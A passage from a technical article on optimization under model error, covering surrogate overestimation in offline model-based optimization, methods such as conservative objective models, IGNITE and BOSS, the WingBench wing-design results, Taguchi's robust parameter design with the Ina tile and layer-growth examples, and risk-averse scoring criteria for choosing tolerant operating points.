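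When there are more settings, the search has more ways to leave the data. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) points out that valid designs often occupy only a thin sheet within the space of all settings. Most directions lead off the sheet, and any overestimate there draws the search towards it. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) notes that the errors also accumulate, because each step starts where the last one ended.

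A surrogate that is accurate on average can still have false optima. If it badly overestimates one setting in a thousand, an engineer who checks 100 random settings has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. But a search through 1,000 candidates has a 63% chance of including at least one of the bad estimates, and it will choose that candidate if the estimate is the highest. Ma and Zhao prove that a surrogate's R², the usual measure of fit, can be arbitrarily close to perfect while the surrogate ranks the worst candidate first.

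In a test of 432 fitted surrogates, on design tasks where the true result of every candidate was known, the rank correlation between R² and the shortfall of the chosen design was as low as 0.33 in one condition. A much better check was to draw a set of candidates, let the surrogate choose one, and test that choice. Its rank correlation with the performance of the search was between 0.89 and 0.99. Engineers have to repeat the check after retraining the surrogate, because a new fit has new errors.

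Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) review an even stronger negative result in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*. Some functions have a single valley and are easy to minimize and to learn accurately on average, yet no method can reliably get close to the minimum from a reasonable number of past samples, because the samples rarely contain the information that determines where it is. Qian and colleagues prove that for several standard searches, it is enough for the surrogate to be accurate at the points the search visits.

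### Lowering the predictions where the search goes

Conservative objective models, the 2021 method of Trabucco and colleagues, apply a similar idea. During training, the method takes settings from the data, runs 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current surrogate, and records where each run ends. It then adjusts the surrogate to reduce

½·(average squared error on the data) + α·(average prediction where the ascent ends − average prediction on the data)

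The part multiplied by α lowers the predictions at the end points, where false peaks are likely, and raises them on the data so that the surrogate doesn't underestimate everything. False peaks remain if α is too small, but the search never leaves the data if it is too large. The final search starts from the best recorded setting and takes the same 50 steps, so it stays roughly within the region that training has corrected.

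Trabucco and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the corrected surrogate doesn't overestimate results close to the data. They tested their method on seven tasks, including protein sequences, robot shapes and superconducting materials. It was the best on four, and overall it outperformed the best earlier method by a factor of 1.16.

The correction adjusts the height of predictions without accounting for the width of peaks. If the records include a good result on a true sharp peak, the method is not designed to remove that peak.

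### Penalizing sensitivity to the surrogate's weights

*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) objects that conservative models correct only the places that the first steps of ascent reach. Its method, IGNITE, instead limits how much the surrogate's predictions change when its weights change. The paper argues that if some nearby set of weights describes the real process, and predictions hardly vary across that neighbourhood, the surrogate's predictions must be close to the truth.

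Let h be the surrogate's average prediction over the data. IGNITE defines sharpness as the largest change in h that any change of the weights up to length ρ can cause. For small changes this is approximately

ρ·‖∇h‖

where ∇h is the gradient of h with respect to the weights and ‖∇h‖ is its length. Training then fits the data as well as possible while keeping this quantity below a threshold ε. Dao and colleagues set ρ to 0.05 and ε to 0.1.

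Reducing the length of a gradient normally requires second derivatives for every pair of weights, which take too much computation for a large network. IGNITE avoids computing them. At each training step, it computes ∇h on a batch of data, moves the weights a small distance r along ∇h, and computes the gradient again. The difference between the two gradients, divided by r, approximates how ‖∇h‖ changes with each weight. IGNITE then updates the weights to reduce both prediction error and sharpness. A multiplier λ sets the balance between them, rising while the sharpness is above ε and falling while it is below.

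Dao and colleagues added IGNITE to 11 existing optimizers on four tasks. Two tasks were to choose the dimensions of simulated robots, and two were to find DNA sequences that bind strongly to a protein. Each optimizer proposed 128 designs and was scored on the best one, averaged over 16 runs. Scores improved in 35 of the 44 cases, stayed the same in five and fell in four. The largest gain was 9.6%, and the improved cases gained 1.91% on average. These percentages are points on a normalized scale, so a rise from 0.255 to 0.282 counts as 2.7%. The average gain over all 44 cases is about 1.5 points, and many of the gains are smaller than the variation between runs.

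On the task of designing a four-legged robot called Ant, correcting the surrogate's predictions where the search goes helped far more than making them less sensitive to changes in its weights. The best design already in the data scores 0.565. Plain gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate reached only 0.303, and IGNITE, which reduces the sensitivity, raised this to 0.320. Conservative objective models, which correct the predictions, reached 0.897 without IGNITE and 0.901 with it.

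The companion method BOSS, from *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), adds random noise to the surrogate's weights and measures the probability that the average prediction shifts by more than a threshold. During training, one part adjusts the noise to make large shifts more likely, while the other adjusts the surrogate to make them less likely. BOSS improved 56 of 66 cases, by 2.08 points on average. The largest gain, 30 points, accounts for about a quarter of the total gain, and without it the average is about 1.6. In one experiment, optimizers without BOSS were ahead early in the search but fell behind later, which fits the idea that errors matter more as the search moves further from the data.

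Neither IGNITE nor BOSS measures how well a design tolerates errors in its settings, because both disturb the model's weights and not the settings. Both also average the predictions over the data before measuring any change, so a narrow peak that covers few data points hardly affects the penalty, and the penalty doesn't measure the peak's width. The benchmarks score each design as if it were built exactly as specified. To find out whether either method leads to tolerant designs, researchers would have to add small errors to the robots' dimensions and score the robots again. That test has no direct equivalent for the DNA tasks, because a sequence has no small setting errors.

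### Policies that exploit a simulator

Engineers can use a simulator in place of a surrogate when they train a control policy. Training keeps any behaviour that scores well in the simulation, even if the score comes from a simulation error. In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim in a physics simulator that advanced time in discrete steps. The steps were accurate enough for ordinary movements, but some creatures twitched small body parts so quickly that numerical errors built up and pushed them through the water at impossible speeds.

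A policy is more exposed to such errors than a fixed operating point because it chooses actions repeatedly, and each time it can pick one whose value the model overestimates. Varying the simulator during training makes it harder for the policy to depend on any one error.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, 2026) measures how large the false gain can be when a model learned from data predicts what a policy would achieve. In a simulation of refugee matching, where a policy decides where each refugee goes, model-based methods estimated stable gains of around 60% even when the true effect was zero. If the destination makes no difference, the predicted outcomes still differ because of noise, so a policy that always picks the highest prediction appears to improve outcomes.

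Published studies report gains of 22–75%, so the false gain is as large as many that researchers believe are real. Bastani also examined 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* and found that 53 relied on this kind of evaluation. Assigning refugees is very different from controlling a reactor, so the 60% figure won't carry over, but plant operators who judge a new policy by the simulator that trained it are making the same mistake.

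### How often do optimizers choose sharp optima?

A learned optimizer might choose a sharp optimum for the reasons above, but none of the studies described here counts how often a recommended setting is sharp, either in the surrogate or in the process. The closest evidence is about how often recommendations fail outright.

*WingBench* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) had language-model agents and conventional optimizers design aircraft wings described by 38 variables. A learned surrogate predicts a wing's lift-to-drag ratio in about a second, while a detailed flow simulation takes about 30 processor-hours. The simulation sometimes returns no score, because the software can't divide the space around the wing into a usable mesh or the flow calculation doesn't finish.

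The agents recommended 90 wings before they had any results from the detailed simulation, and 64 of these received a valid score. Each of the four conventional optimizers that used the surrogate got valid scores for only 7 to 13 out of 30. The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents could study a large data set of earlier wings, while the conventional methods started from 62 simulation results. After four simulations, 87 of the agents' 90 recommendations were valid.

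The worst outcome came from an optimizer that ran its whole search on the surrogate and then tested the 32 wings with the highest predictions. It did this ten times for wings at low lift, and none of the 320 tests returned a score. At medium lift, 26% of tests did. That share rose to 77% when the same type of search used each simulation result to change its later proposals.

The optimizer's curse worsened as one agent searched harder. The surrogate predicted a score of 32.76 for the agent's first wing, and the simulation gave 32.06. The agent later found a wing with a predicted score of 35.70, but the simulation gave 33.15, so the overestimate grew from 0.70 to 2.55. The agent then subtracted a penalty for distance from the data, and its next wing scored 33.40.

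Yang and colleagues also trained models to predict which wings would fail. On the original data, these models had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.71, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On wings proposed by the optimizers, their AUC ranged from 0.41 to 0.75, so in some cases the predictions were worse than guessing.

These failures don't show that a shape is fragile, because some come from the software. A different mesh setting produced usable meshes for 605 of 1,913 failed shapes. A valid score doesn't show that a wing is robust either, because the benchmark doesn't simulate manufacturing errors. It averages each wing's performance over three speeds, but by Li, Huyse and Padula's argument, three conditions are too few to prevent a search with 38 variables from fitting the wing to exactly those speeds.

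Learned models may also have fewer sharp optima than the theory suggests, because smooth surrogates miss narrow peaks. In the earlier example with two peaks, the part of peak A above half its height is 0.24 degrees wide. If a plant tests one temperature per degree, the chance that a test lands there is about 24%, while at least two tests will land on the upper half of peak B. A surrogate fitted to those results will usually contain B but not A. Even if a test lands on A, a Gaussian process with a long length scale may treat the high reading as measurement noise.

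This protection weakens as data accumulate. In the spacecraft example, the search found the sensitive optimum only after more trials. Smoothing can also hide a cliff as easily as a peak, making the recommended setting more dangerous than it looks.

The search method also affects which optimum is chosen. An evolution strategy tests random variations around its current solution and moves towards those that score well. It therefore favours solutions that score well on average across these variations, which act much like setting error. With a spread of 0.3 degrees, it would prefer peak B to the higher peak A. Engineers can also average over variations deliberately to avoid fragile optima. In 2018, Lehman, Chen, Clune and Stanley found that walking policies trained with evolution strategies tolerated random changes to their weights better than policies trained with other methods, though this result,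 too, concerns weights rather than settings.

The preference for broad peaks fades if the cloud shrinks as the search converges, as it normally does in CMA-ES, a widely used evolution strategy. This preference also doesn't help where the surrogate is wrong over a broad region. WingBench used CMA-ES in the search that produced 320 failed tests out of 320.

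## Robust parameter design and how it uses noise factors

Engineers at a plant whose best operating point is sharp can pay for more precise control, or they can look for other settings at which the same variation does less damage. Genichi Taguchi, a Japanese engineer who worked at a state telecommunications laboratory in the 1950s, turned the second option into an experimental method called parameter design.

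### The Ina tile case

The usual example is a tile factory. Kawamura describes it in *品質管理・品質設計のためのデータ分析*, a lecture series on data analysis for quality control, drawing on a 1999 book by Taguchi. In 1953 the company Ina Seito stacked unfired tiles on cars and sent them through a tunnel kiln. Many tiles in the trial runs came out warped, and their sizes varied because the kiln was hotter in some places than in others. Kawamura's *品質工学における統計的手法の開発* (2012) adds that burners heated the kiln from outside, so tiles near the walls got hotter and shrank more.

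Evening out the kiln's temperature by adding heat sources, circulating the hot air or leaving more space between the tiles would have required an expensive redesign. Taguchi instead varied the clay recipe and measured tiles from seven positions in the kiln. The size of a tile depended strongly on its position when the clay had no lime, but with 5% lime, tiles from all seven positions were nearly the same size, although the kiln's temperature was as uneven as before. Kawamura says the mechanism is unknown.

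English-language accounts give more dramatic figures. *Recent Developments in Quality Control* (Mullins, 1991) reports that the kiln cost $2 million and that correcting its temperature would have cost about $500,000. Raising the lime content from 1% to 5% cut the share of defective tiles from around 30% to about 1%. Lime was the cheapest ingredient, and the experiment also showed that the factory could use less agalmatolite, the most expensive one.

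The accounts disagree on several details. Mullins describes a West German kiln and an eight-run experiment with two levels of lime, while Kawamura describes an Italian kiln and a 27-run array with three levels. Mullins mentions laboratory work before the production trial, so the two may be describing different experiments, but that doesn't explain why the kilns differ. A help page from the software company Minitab, *What is a Taguchi design (also called an orthogonal array)?*, says that a new kiln would have been too expensive, whereas in Mullins's version the kiln was new. Tatebayashi and Nagata (2021), in *Consideration of Taguchi Method for Kototsukuri-Shihou*, confirm the date and the seven positions. The costs and defect rates come from books by Taguchi and his co-authors, so they are best read as his own account.

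### Quadratic loss, and two ways to reduce it

Taguchi measured poor quality by how far a result y falls from its target T:

loss = k·(y − T)²

Ordinary inspection only checks whether a product is within its limits. In *Strengths and Limitations of Taguchi's Contributions to Quality, Manufacturing, and Process Engineering*, Maghsoodloo, Ozdemir and colleagues give the example of a resistor specified at 5 ohms, plus or minus 0.1. A resistor of 5.099 ohms passes and one of 5.101 fails, though nobody could notice the difference in use. If a resistor exactly at the limit costs its user $0.30, then k, the coefficient in Taguchi's quadratic loss function, is 0.30/0.1², or $30 per square ohm.

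To find the average loss, split y − T into the deviation from the mean, y − mean, and the error of the mean, mean − T. When this sum is squared and averaged, the cross term vanishes, because deviations from the mean average zero. What remains is

expected loss = k·[(mean − T)² + variance]

A batch of resistors centred on 5 ohms with a standard deviation of 0.05 ohms therefore loses an average of 7.5 cents per resistor. A batch with no scatter loses the same amount if every resistor is 0.05 ohms off target.

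Taguchi also used the loss function to set factory tolerances. Mullins describes Taguchi's example of a television circuit that should supply 115 volts. If a deviation of 25 volts costs the average customer 30,000 yen, the loss function's constant k is 48 yen per square volt, and a set that leaves the factory at 112 volts causes an expected loss of 432 yen. The factory can correct the voltage by replacing one resistor, which costs 100 yen. On this reasoning, it should correct every set that is more than 1.4 volts off, because the expected loss then exceeds the cost of the repair. Mullins admits that estimating such a loss function is difficult in practice.

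The same circuit shows the difference between parameter design and tolerance design. Its output depends on the gain of a transistor, which may drift by 30% either way over ten years. With a nominal gain of 20, the output is on its target of 115 volts, but the drift spreads it over 23 volts. At a gain of 40, the curve of voltage against gain is flatter, so the same drift spreads the output over only 5 volts. The average is then too high, but the designer can bring it back to the target with a resistor that shifts the voltage without changing the spread. This is parameter design, and the components are as cheap as before. Tolerance design means paying more for a transistor that drifts less. Taguchi recommended it only where parameter design leaves too much variation, and he argued that American companies tended to go straight to tolerance design.

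### Control-by-noise interactions

Parameter design works only if some control factor changes how strongly the noise acts. The simplest model, from Georgia Tech's notes, has two control factors, x₁ and x₂, and one noise factor, z:

y = m + a·x₁ + (b + g·x₂)·z

Here m is a constant, a is the effect of x₁ on the result, and the bracket is the effect of the noise. If z averages zero, the transmitted variance is

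(b + g·x₂)²·var(z)

The engineer chooses x₂ to make the bracket small. At x₂ = −b/g the noise has no effect, provided the process can run there. The factor x₁ doesn't appear in the variance, so the engineer can use it to move the mean to its target. In the tile factory, z is the temperature at a tile's position and x₂ is the lime content.

The number g measures the control-by-noise interaction, which is how much the control factor changes the effect of the noise. If g is zero, the noise acts with strength b at every setting, so no choice of x₂ reduces the variation. The only remaining option is to reduce var(z), which usually costs more.

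Setting error can be treated the same way, with the slope of the response in place of the bracketed term. Moving the operating point reduces the scatter only if the response is curved, because a straight line has the same slope everywhere and so passes on the same share of the error at every operating point.

When there are several noise factors, each has its own bracket. *A reinforced learning approach to optimal design under model uncertainty* (2023) gives an example with three control factors and three noise factors, where the engineer tries to bring all three brackets close to zero at once. Three equations in three unknowns normally have one solution, but it may lie outside the range in which the process can run, so the engineer often has to compromise. *Targeted Variance Reduction* (2024), a Bayesian optimization method, uses the same interactions between control and noise factors to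 search simulators for robust settings.

### Running every setting under every noise condition

To find these interactions, the experimenter has to vary the noise factors on purpose. A manufacturer can't control the humidity in customers' homes, but it can test a product in both damp and dry air in a laboratory.

Taguchi's plan, called a crossed array, uses two lists. The control array lists the combinations of control factor settings to try, and the noise array lists the noise conditions. The experimenter runs every combination under every condition, so 16 combinations and 8 conditions need 128 measurements.

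The arrays are usually orthogonal, meaning that for any two factors, every pair of levels occurs equally often. This lets experimenters calculate each factor's average effect separately from the others. Minitab's example fits seven two-level factors into eight runs, where testing every combination would take 128. With so few runs, some effects of factors acting together can't be distinguished from the effects of single factors.

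George Box, a statistician who explained and criticized Taguchi's work, illustrated the crossed array with a cake mix, and Mullins reproduces his figures. A tasting panel scores the current recipe 6.7 out of 10 when the cake is baked as instructed. Eight variations in flour, sugar and egg score between 3.0 and 6.9, so the current recipe looks close to the best. But customers' ovens differ, and people misjudge baking times. When temperature and time are both shifted up or down, the current recipe scores 3.4 to 5.4. A recipe with more flour, less sugar and more egg scores 6.9 when baked as instructed and 5.0 to 6.0 under the shifted conditions. Without the noise array, the experiment would have left the company with a fragile optimum.

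Once the data are in, the analyst calculates the mean and the variance of each row of the control array across the noise conditions. The variance usually enters as its logarithm, ln s². If the result has a target value, the optimization has two steps:

1. Set the factors that affect the spread to the levels where the spread is smallest.
2. Move the mean to the target with an adjustment factor, one that affects the mean but not the spread.

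The 2013 draft of ISO's *Applications of statistical and related methods to new technology and product development* (2014), the international standard for parameter design, justifies this order by comparing it to a voice recording. A listener can easily turn up a recording that is too quiet, but can do little about background noise.

For results that should be as large or as small as possible, Georgia Tech reverses the order because moving the mean is usually the harder task. Maghsoodloo and colleagues show how little the spread can matter. They compare two sets of cables under a loss of k/y², where y is the breaking strength and 1.4 is the lowest acceptable value. One set has strengths from 1.5 to 1.7 and the other from 1.9 to 7.9. The stronger set has 860 times the variance, but its average loss is $1,091 per cable, compared with $3,759 for the weaker set.

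The last stage is a confirmation run at the recommended settings, which is necessary because the array contains only a small share of the possible combinations, so the recommended one has often never been run. The recommendation is also exposed to the optimizer's curse, because the same measurements are used to choose the settings and to predict their performance. Mori (2018) surveyed 159 Japanese case studies from 2003 to 2012, most of which used an 18-run control array. In 61% of the studies, the chosen optimum, when tested, didn't beat the best run already in the experiment. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since the best of 18 measured values is itself partly luck, but it shows why engineers shouldn't skip the confirmation run.

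### The layer-growth experiment

AT&T used a crossed array to improve a machine that deposits a layer on wafers. The target thickness was 14.5 micrometres. The wafers sat on a rotating support with several flat sides, called facets. Thickness depended on where a wafer sat, so the two noise factors were location (top or bottom of the support) and facet (four levels). The eight control factors included the support's rotation method (A), deposition temperature (C), deposition time (D) and gas nozzle position (H). Each control factor had two levels, coded −1 and +1. The experiment had 16 control settings and 128 measurements.

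Layer thickness varied much less in some runs than in others. In one run with the nozzle in position 2, the layer was about 14.2 micrometres thick on wafers at the bottom and about 15.4 on wafers at the top. In a run with the nozzle in position 6, all eight measurements were between 14.03 and 14.28.

The analysis in Georgia Tech's notes first treats mean and spread separately:

mean = 14.352 + 0.402·D

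ln s² = −1.822 + 0.619·A − 0.982·H

The engineer first reduces the spread by choosing continuous rotation (A = −1) and nozzle position 6 (H = +1), then sets the mean to 14.5, which gives D = 0.368, a deposition time about two thirds of the way from the short level to the long one. Deposition time is a good adjustment factor because it doesn't appear in the equation for the spread.

A response model describes the thickness itself in terms of control factors, noise factors and their interactions. In this experiment, three noise effects remain in the equation: location, a contrast of facets 1 and 2 with facets 3 and 4, and a contrast of facets 1 and 4 with facets 2 and 3. The recommended settings change A from +1 to −1, C from +1 to −1 and H from −1 to +1.

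| Noise effect | Coefficient | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0.330 − 0.239·H | 0.569 | 0.091 |
| First facet contrast | −0.090 − 0.083·C | −0.173 | −0.007 |
| Second facet contrast | −0.082·A·H | 0.082 | 0.082 |

Moving the nozzle reduces the location coefficient from 0.569 to 0.091. The average gap between top and bottom is twice this coefficient, so it shrinks from 1.14 to 0.18 micrometres.

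If each noise variable takes the values −1 and +1 equally often, the transmitted variance is the sum of the squared coefficients. It falls from 0.360 to 0.015, so the standard deviation falls from 0.60 to 0.12 micrometres, or 80%. Georgia Tech gives a reduction of only 37% for the same three changes, without stating the baseline. The reduction in the raw data is between these two figures. The pooled standard deviation is 0.78 across the four runs with the old levels of A and H, and 0.26 across the four with the new levels, two thirds lower. The changes clearly help, but a confirmation run would be needed to say by how much.

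The equation for ln s² gives rotation (A) a large effect, but in the response model A doesn't change the transmitted variance, because (0.082·A·H)² is the same for every combination of levels. The measurements support the equation for ln s². Within a run and location, the thickest and thinnest of the four facets differ by 0.22 micrometres on average under continuous rotation and by 0.96 under oscillating rotation. But the pattern changes between runs, with facet 3 the thinnest in one and the thickest in another, so an equation that keeps only the largest effects misses most of this variation.

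### The leaf springs that missed their target

In the leaf-spring experiment, the aim was a free height of 8 inches, whatever the temperature of the quench oil. Georgia Tech's analysis finds that the heating temperature (B), heating time (C) and hold-down time (E) affect the mean, while only the heating time affects the spread:

mean height = 7.636 + 0.111·B + 0.088·C + 0.052·E

ln s² = −3.689 + 1.090·C

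The first step is to choose the shorter heating time, 23 seconds instead of 25, which cuts the standard deviation of the height from about 0.27 inches to 0.09. The second step, bringing the mean height to 8 inches, fails. Even with B and E at their high levels, the mean is only 7.71 inches. Reaching 8 would require setting both to 2.78, far outside the tested range of −1 to +1. That corresponds to heating at about 1916 °F, but the experiment never went above 1880 °F.

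The two-step procedure fails because heating time affects both the spread and the mean, and the remaining factors are too weak to make up the lost height. Georgia Tech suggests ignoring it and setting all three factors high, which gives a mean of 7.89 inches but also the larger spread.

The two heating times have nearly equal expected quadratic losses. The loss is k·(0.29² + 0.09²), or about 0.092k, for the short time and k·(0.11² + 0.27²), or about 0.087k, for the long one. If the two equations also hold between the tested levels, heating for 24 seconds reduces the loss to about 0.066k. Minimizing the expected loss directly can find this compromise, but reducing the spread first and then correcting the mean can't.

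### The dispute over signal-to-noise ratios

In the 1950s, as Tatebayashi and Nagata report, Taguchi analysed the average and the range of the wattage in an experiment on sealing light bulbs, and interactions in the tile experiment. Analysing interactions was laborious, and in the 1970s he introduced a shortcut that combines mean and spread in one number, the signal-to-noise ratio. For a result with a target value it is

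SN = 10·log₁₀(mean²/s²)

The analyst calculates one SN ratio for each row of the control array and picks the factor levels with the highest average SN ratios. *Quality Control, Robust Design and the Taguchi Method* (1989) recounts how the method reached AT&T Bell Laboratories in 1980, when researchers there used it in a chip fabrication experiment. By 1988, another Bell Laboratories paper, *A Theory of Performance Measures in Parameter Design*, had called the two-step procedures "controversial".

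Much of the controversy concerned the SN ratio. Suppose one setting gives a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another gives a mean of 20 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The SN ratios are 20 and 22.5, so the analyst chooses the second setting, although it has more spread. This is the right choice if the adjustment factor scales the response, because halving the mean then also halves the standard deviation to 0.75. But if adjustment only shifts the mean, the standard deviation stays at 1.5 and the first setting is better.

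Kawamura's 2012 paper derives the case in which the ratio works. Suppose the standard deviation is φ times the mean, where φ depends on some control factors and the mean can be adjusted by another. The expected loss is then k·[φ²·mean² + (mean − T)²]. The best mean is T/(1 + φ²), slightly below the target, and the loss there is

k·T²·φ²/(1 + φ²)

This loss depends only on φ and falls as φ gets smaller. The SN ratio rises as φ falls, so maximizing the ratio minimizes the loss. *Performance-Measures Independent of Adjustment*, part of a debate among statisticians, also states that the result holds only under certain assumptions about the loss and the process.

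The ratios for results that should be as small or as large as possible drew stronger objections. The smaller-the-better ratio is −10·log₁₀ of the average of y², and that average is almost exactly the squared mean plus the variance. The ratio correctly measures quadratic loss, since the target is zero, but engineers can't use it to identify which factors make the process robust. *Chapter 12 Supplemental Text Material*, which accompanies a textbook on experimental design, points out that a high ratio doesn't show whether a factor lowered the mean or the spread, and recommends against using these ratios at all.

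The textbook supplement also criticizes the size of crossed arrays. Its example is an experiment that measured the force needed to pull a connector off a nylon tube. The experimenters used 72 runs to test four control factors at three levels and three noise factors at two levels, but still couldn't separate interactions between control factors from the effects of single factors. A combined array with all seven factors at two levels would have taken 32 runs.

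Ignoring those interactions can lead to the wrong settings. In a small invented table in the same supplement, choosing the level with the best average for each factor gives a combination that scores 13, while another combination scores 14. A confirmation run wouldn't reveal the mistake, because its result would match the 13 in the table. The confirmation in the connector experiment had a different weakness, which was that all five tests used the low level of every noise factor. They could confirm that the connection was strong, but not that it would stay strong when the noise factors changed.

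Box objected to the way Taguchi's followers tested for significance. In a study of speedometer cables, the analyst used the seven smallest of 15 effects to estimate random error and declared the other eight significant. The textbook supplement applies the same procedure to 15 random numbers and finds five "significant" effects where none exist. According to the supplement, Box's 1988 reanalysis of the cable data correctly identified two important factors. Box also took part in the wider debate in Nair, Abraham and colleagues' *Taguchi's parameter design*, a 35-page panel discussion published in *Technometrics* in 1992.

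Taguchi's supporters often replied that the methods work, and many companies did report successes. According to the textbook supplement, most of these came from industries with no tradition of designed experiments, where even an inefficient experiment was better than guesswork or changing one factor at a time. It also notes that large experiments are less of a drawback where products are cheap and made in large numbers.

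Tatebayashi and Nagata offer a better defence. A change in natural variation is hard to detect without many samples, but an experimenter who deliberately sets the noise factors to extreme values can see it in a few. They also report that two of the disputed ratios, smaller-the-better and larger-the-better, came from Taguchi's 1980 visit to the United States, where many engineers worked with defect counts and strengths. Taguchi argued that experimenters shouldn't use such data, and Japanese engineers have hardly used these two ratios since the 1990s. They prefer to study how the output follows an input over its whole range, such as how a car's braking follows the pressure on the pedal. Their ratio compares the slope of that relationship with the scatter around it, and they hope that a process with a steady response will also avoid problems nobody thought to test for.

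In the layer-growth experiment, the SN ratio gives the same levels of A and H as the separate analysis, because the variances of the 16 runs differ by a factor of more than 100 and the squared means by only 17%. Where the mean varies more, the two methods can give different results, and Georgia Tech advises using the SN ratio sparingly.

### What replaced the ratio, and what the standard kept

*Observational Data-Driven Modeling and Optimization of Manufacturing Processes* (2017) reports that statisticians kept Taguchi's aim but mostly turned to fitted response surfaces. In the dual response surface approach, they fit one equation for the mean and another for the variance, as in the spring example. In another approach, they fit a response model to a combined array and use it to calculate the transmitted variance.

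In a crossed array, the variance s² calculated for each row depends on the noise levels the experimenter chose. A response model keeps the coefficients separate from the noise variances, so an engineer can insert the variation measured in the plant and calculate the response variance from it. If that variation later changes, the engineer can recalculate without repeating the experiment, as long as the equation still describes the process.

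Combined arrays need more care than crossed ones. Georgia Tech compares 16-run designs for three control factors and three noise factors. The crossed array can estimate all nine control-by-noise interactions if interactions among three or more factors are negligible. One combined array gives clean estimates of the six factors' individual effects but of none of the interactions, so it is useless for finding robust settings. Another gives clean estimates of the three control factors' effects and six of the interactions. Some designs lie between the two types. *Use of indicator functions to enumerate cross-array designs without direct product structure* (2022) includes a 24-run design for six control factors and three noise factors, where the ordinary crossed array needs 32 runs.

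The international standard ISO 16336, which ISO published in 2014 and confirmed in December 2025, follows Taguchi's approach. It prescribes the SN ratio as the measure of robustness, including the smaller-the-better and larger-the-better versions, and proposes crossed arrays. Its procedure has twelve steps, from defining what the system should ideally do to running a confirmation experiment that checks whether the predicted gain appears. The 2013 draft acknowledges that crossing an 18-run array with a 12-run one takes 216 runs, but calls this feasible in computer simulation. For physical tests, it recommends merging the noise factors into one factor with two or three levels.

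The ISO standard covers manufacturing processes as well as products, but engineers must choose the noise factors themselves. ISO warns that the assessment depends strongly on which factors they include and how far those factors vary, so an SN ratio is meaningful only when compared with others measured under the same noise. A process that tolerated every condition in the noise array may still be fragile to a condition the engineer left out.

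## Objectives that reward tolerance to variation

In parameter design, engineers vary the noise factors in a physical experiment. An optimizer with a surrogate can vary them by calculation instead. For each candidate setting, it draws perhaps a thousand random values of the noise, predicts the result for each one, and combines the predictions into a single score. It searches for the setting with the highest score instead of the highest nominal prediction.

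Setting error is the easiest noise factor to include. The surrogate already takes the setting as an input, so the optimizer only needs predictions at slightly higher and lower settings. Feedstock quality and air temperature have to be added as inputs, and a surrogate can learn their effects only from data in which they varied. If a plant has always bought the same feedstock, its records contain no data on how a different one would behave.

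### Seven ways to score a setting

Let δ be the setting error, so that the plant produces f(x + δ) when the engineer specifies x. Other noise factors enter the formulas in the same way.

The simplest score is the expected value, the average of f(x + δ) over the noise δ. In *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, a survey of such criteria, Royset (2022) considers it suitable when people repeat a decision many times and care little about fluctuations. That roughly fits a plant that sells its output by the tonne, but not a vaccine factory, where an unusually good batch can't make up for a ruined one.

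Engineers who also want consistent results can subtract a multiple of the standard deviation:

score = mean − k·(standard deviation)

The number k sets how much average performance to trade for less scatter. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Robust design optimization for a nonlinear system*, use a version of this score to choose the shape of an electric motor. They minimize a weighted sum of the mean and the standard deviation, each divided by a scaling factor to make the two comparable.

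A third score is the worst result within a radius r of x, the minimum of f(x + δ) over all errors δ no larger than r. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) describes this score as directly relevant to bioprocesses, where plants rarely run a recommended recipe exactly. The engineer has to choose r, because normally distributed errors have no largest value.

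A low quantile is less extreme. The 5% quantile is the value that 95% of results reach or exceed. Daulton and colleagues point out that it has a direct meaning in manufacturing: if the 5% quantile meets the specification, so will at least 95% of the products. But the quantile takes no account of how bad the remaining 5% are. The mean of the worst tail does, because it averages them. If q is the quantile and p is the share of results in the tail, then

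tail mean = q − (average of max(0, q − result)) / p

The subtracted term is never negative, so the tail mean is always at least as pessimistic as the quantile, as *Certifiable Risk-Based Engineering Design Optimization* (2021) explains.

All of these scores except the worst case need a probability distribution for the noise, which the engineer may have estimated badly. To allow for this, distributionally robust optimization scores a setting by its lowest expected value across all distributions close to the estimated one.

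The robustness radius is the largest setting error that still leaves the result at or above a required level. Calculating it doesn't require a noise distribution. In *Maximally Robust Satisficing Bayesian Optimization*, Kinnunen, Mikkola and colleagues (2026) search for the setting where this radius is greatest. Their method is intended for designs that experts develop under careful control and other people then use under looser conditions. They note that the setting with the largest radius can be arbitrarily far from the nominal optimum. When several variables are being set, the radius also depends on their units, so the engineer has to decide how many degrees of error count as much as one bar of pressure.

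### The two peaks again

In the earlier example, peak A has height 100 and width 0.1 degrees, and peak B has height 90 and width 1 degree. The table compares them for normally distributed setting errors with standard deviation s.

| Score | s = 0.02 | s = 0.03 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | A 98.1, B 90.0 | A 95.8, B 90.0 | A 31.6, B 86.2 |
| Mean minus 2 standard deviations | A 92.7, B 89.9 | A 84.6, B 89.8 | A −40.3, B 76.1 |
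| 5% quantile | A 92.6, B 89.9 | A 84.1, B 89.8 | A 0.0, B 75.7 |
| Mean of the worst 5% | A 89.5, B 89.9 | A 78.0, B 89.8 | A 0.0, B 70.2 |

At s = 0.3, B is better on every score. At s = 0.03, A has the higher expected value, but B is better on the other three scores. At s = 0.02, B is better only on the mean of the worst 5%, and the difference is small.

If errors can be as large as 0.3 degrees in either direction, the worst case is 1.1 at A and 86.0 at B. A has the better worst case only if the maximum error is below about 0.046 degrees. If the engineer instead knows only that s is between 0.02 and 0.06, both expected values are lowest at 0.06, where A gives 85.7 and B gives 89.8, so the cautious choice is B.

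B has the larger robustness radius for every required level up to about 89.9. But if the customer requires 95, only A qualifies, because B never gets above 90. A's radius at that level is 0.032 degrees, so a plant with s = 0.03 running at A would meet the requirement about 71% of the time. The best peak therefore depends on the criterion and the required level as well as on the landscape and the noise.

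### Tolerance as a penalty

In machine learning, regularization means adding a penalty to an objective to discourage solutions that fit the data or the model too closely. When errors are small, robust scores are approximately the nominal result minus such a penalty.

With random errors, the penalty is the curvature loss at a peak, which adds up over several settings. If the errors are independent and each has standard deviation s, then

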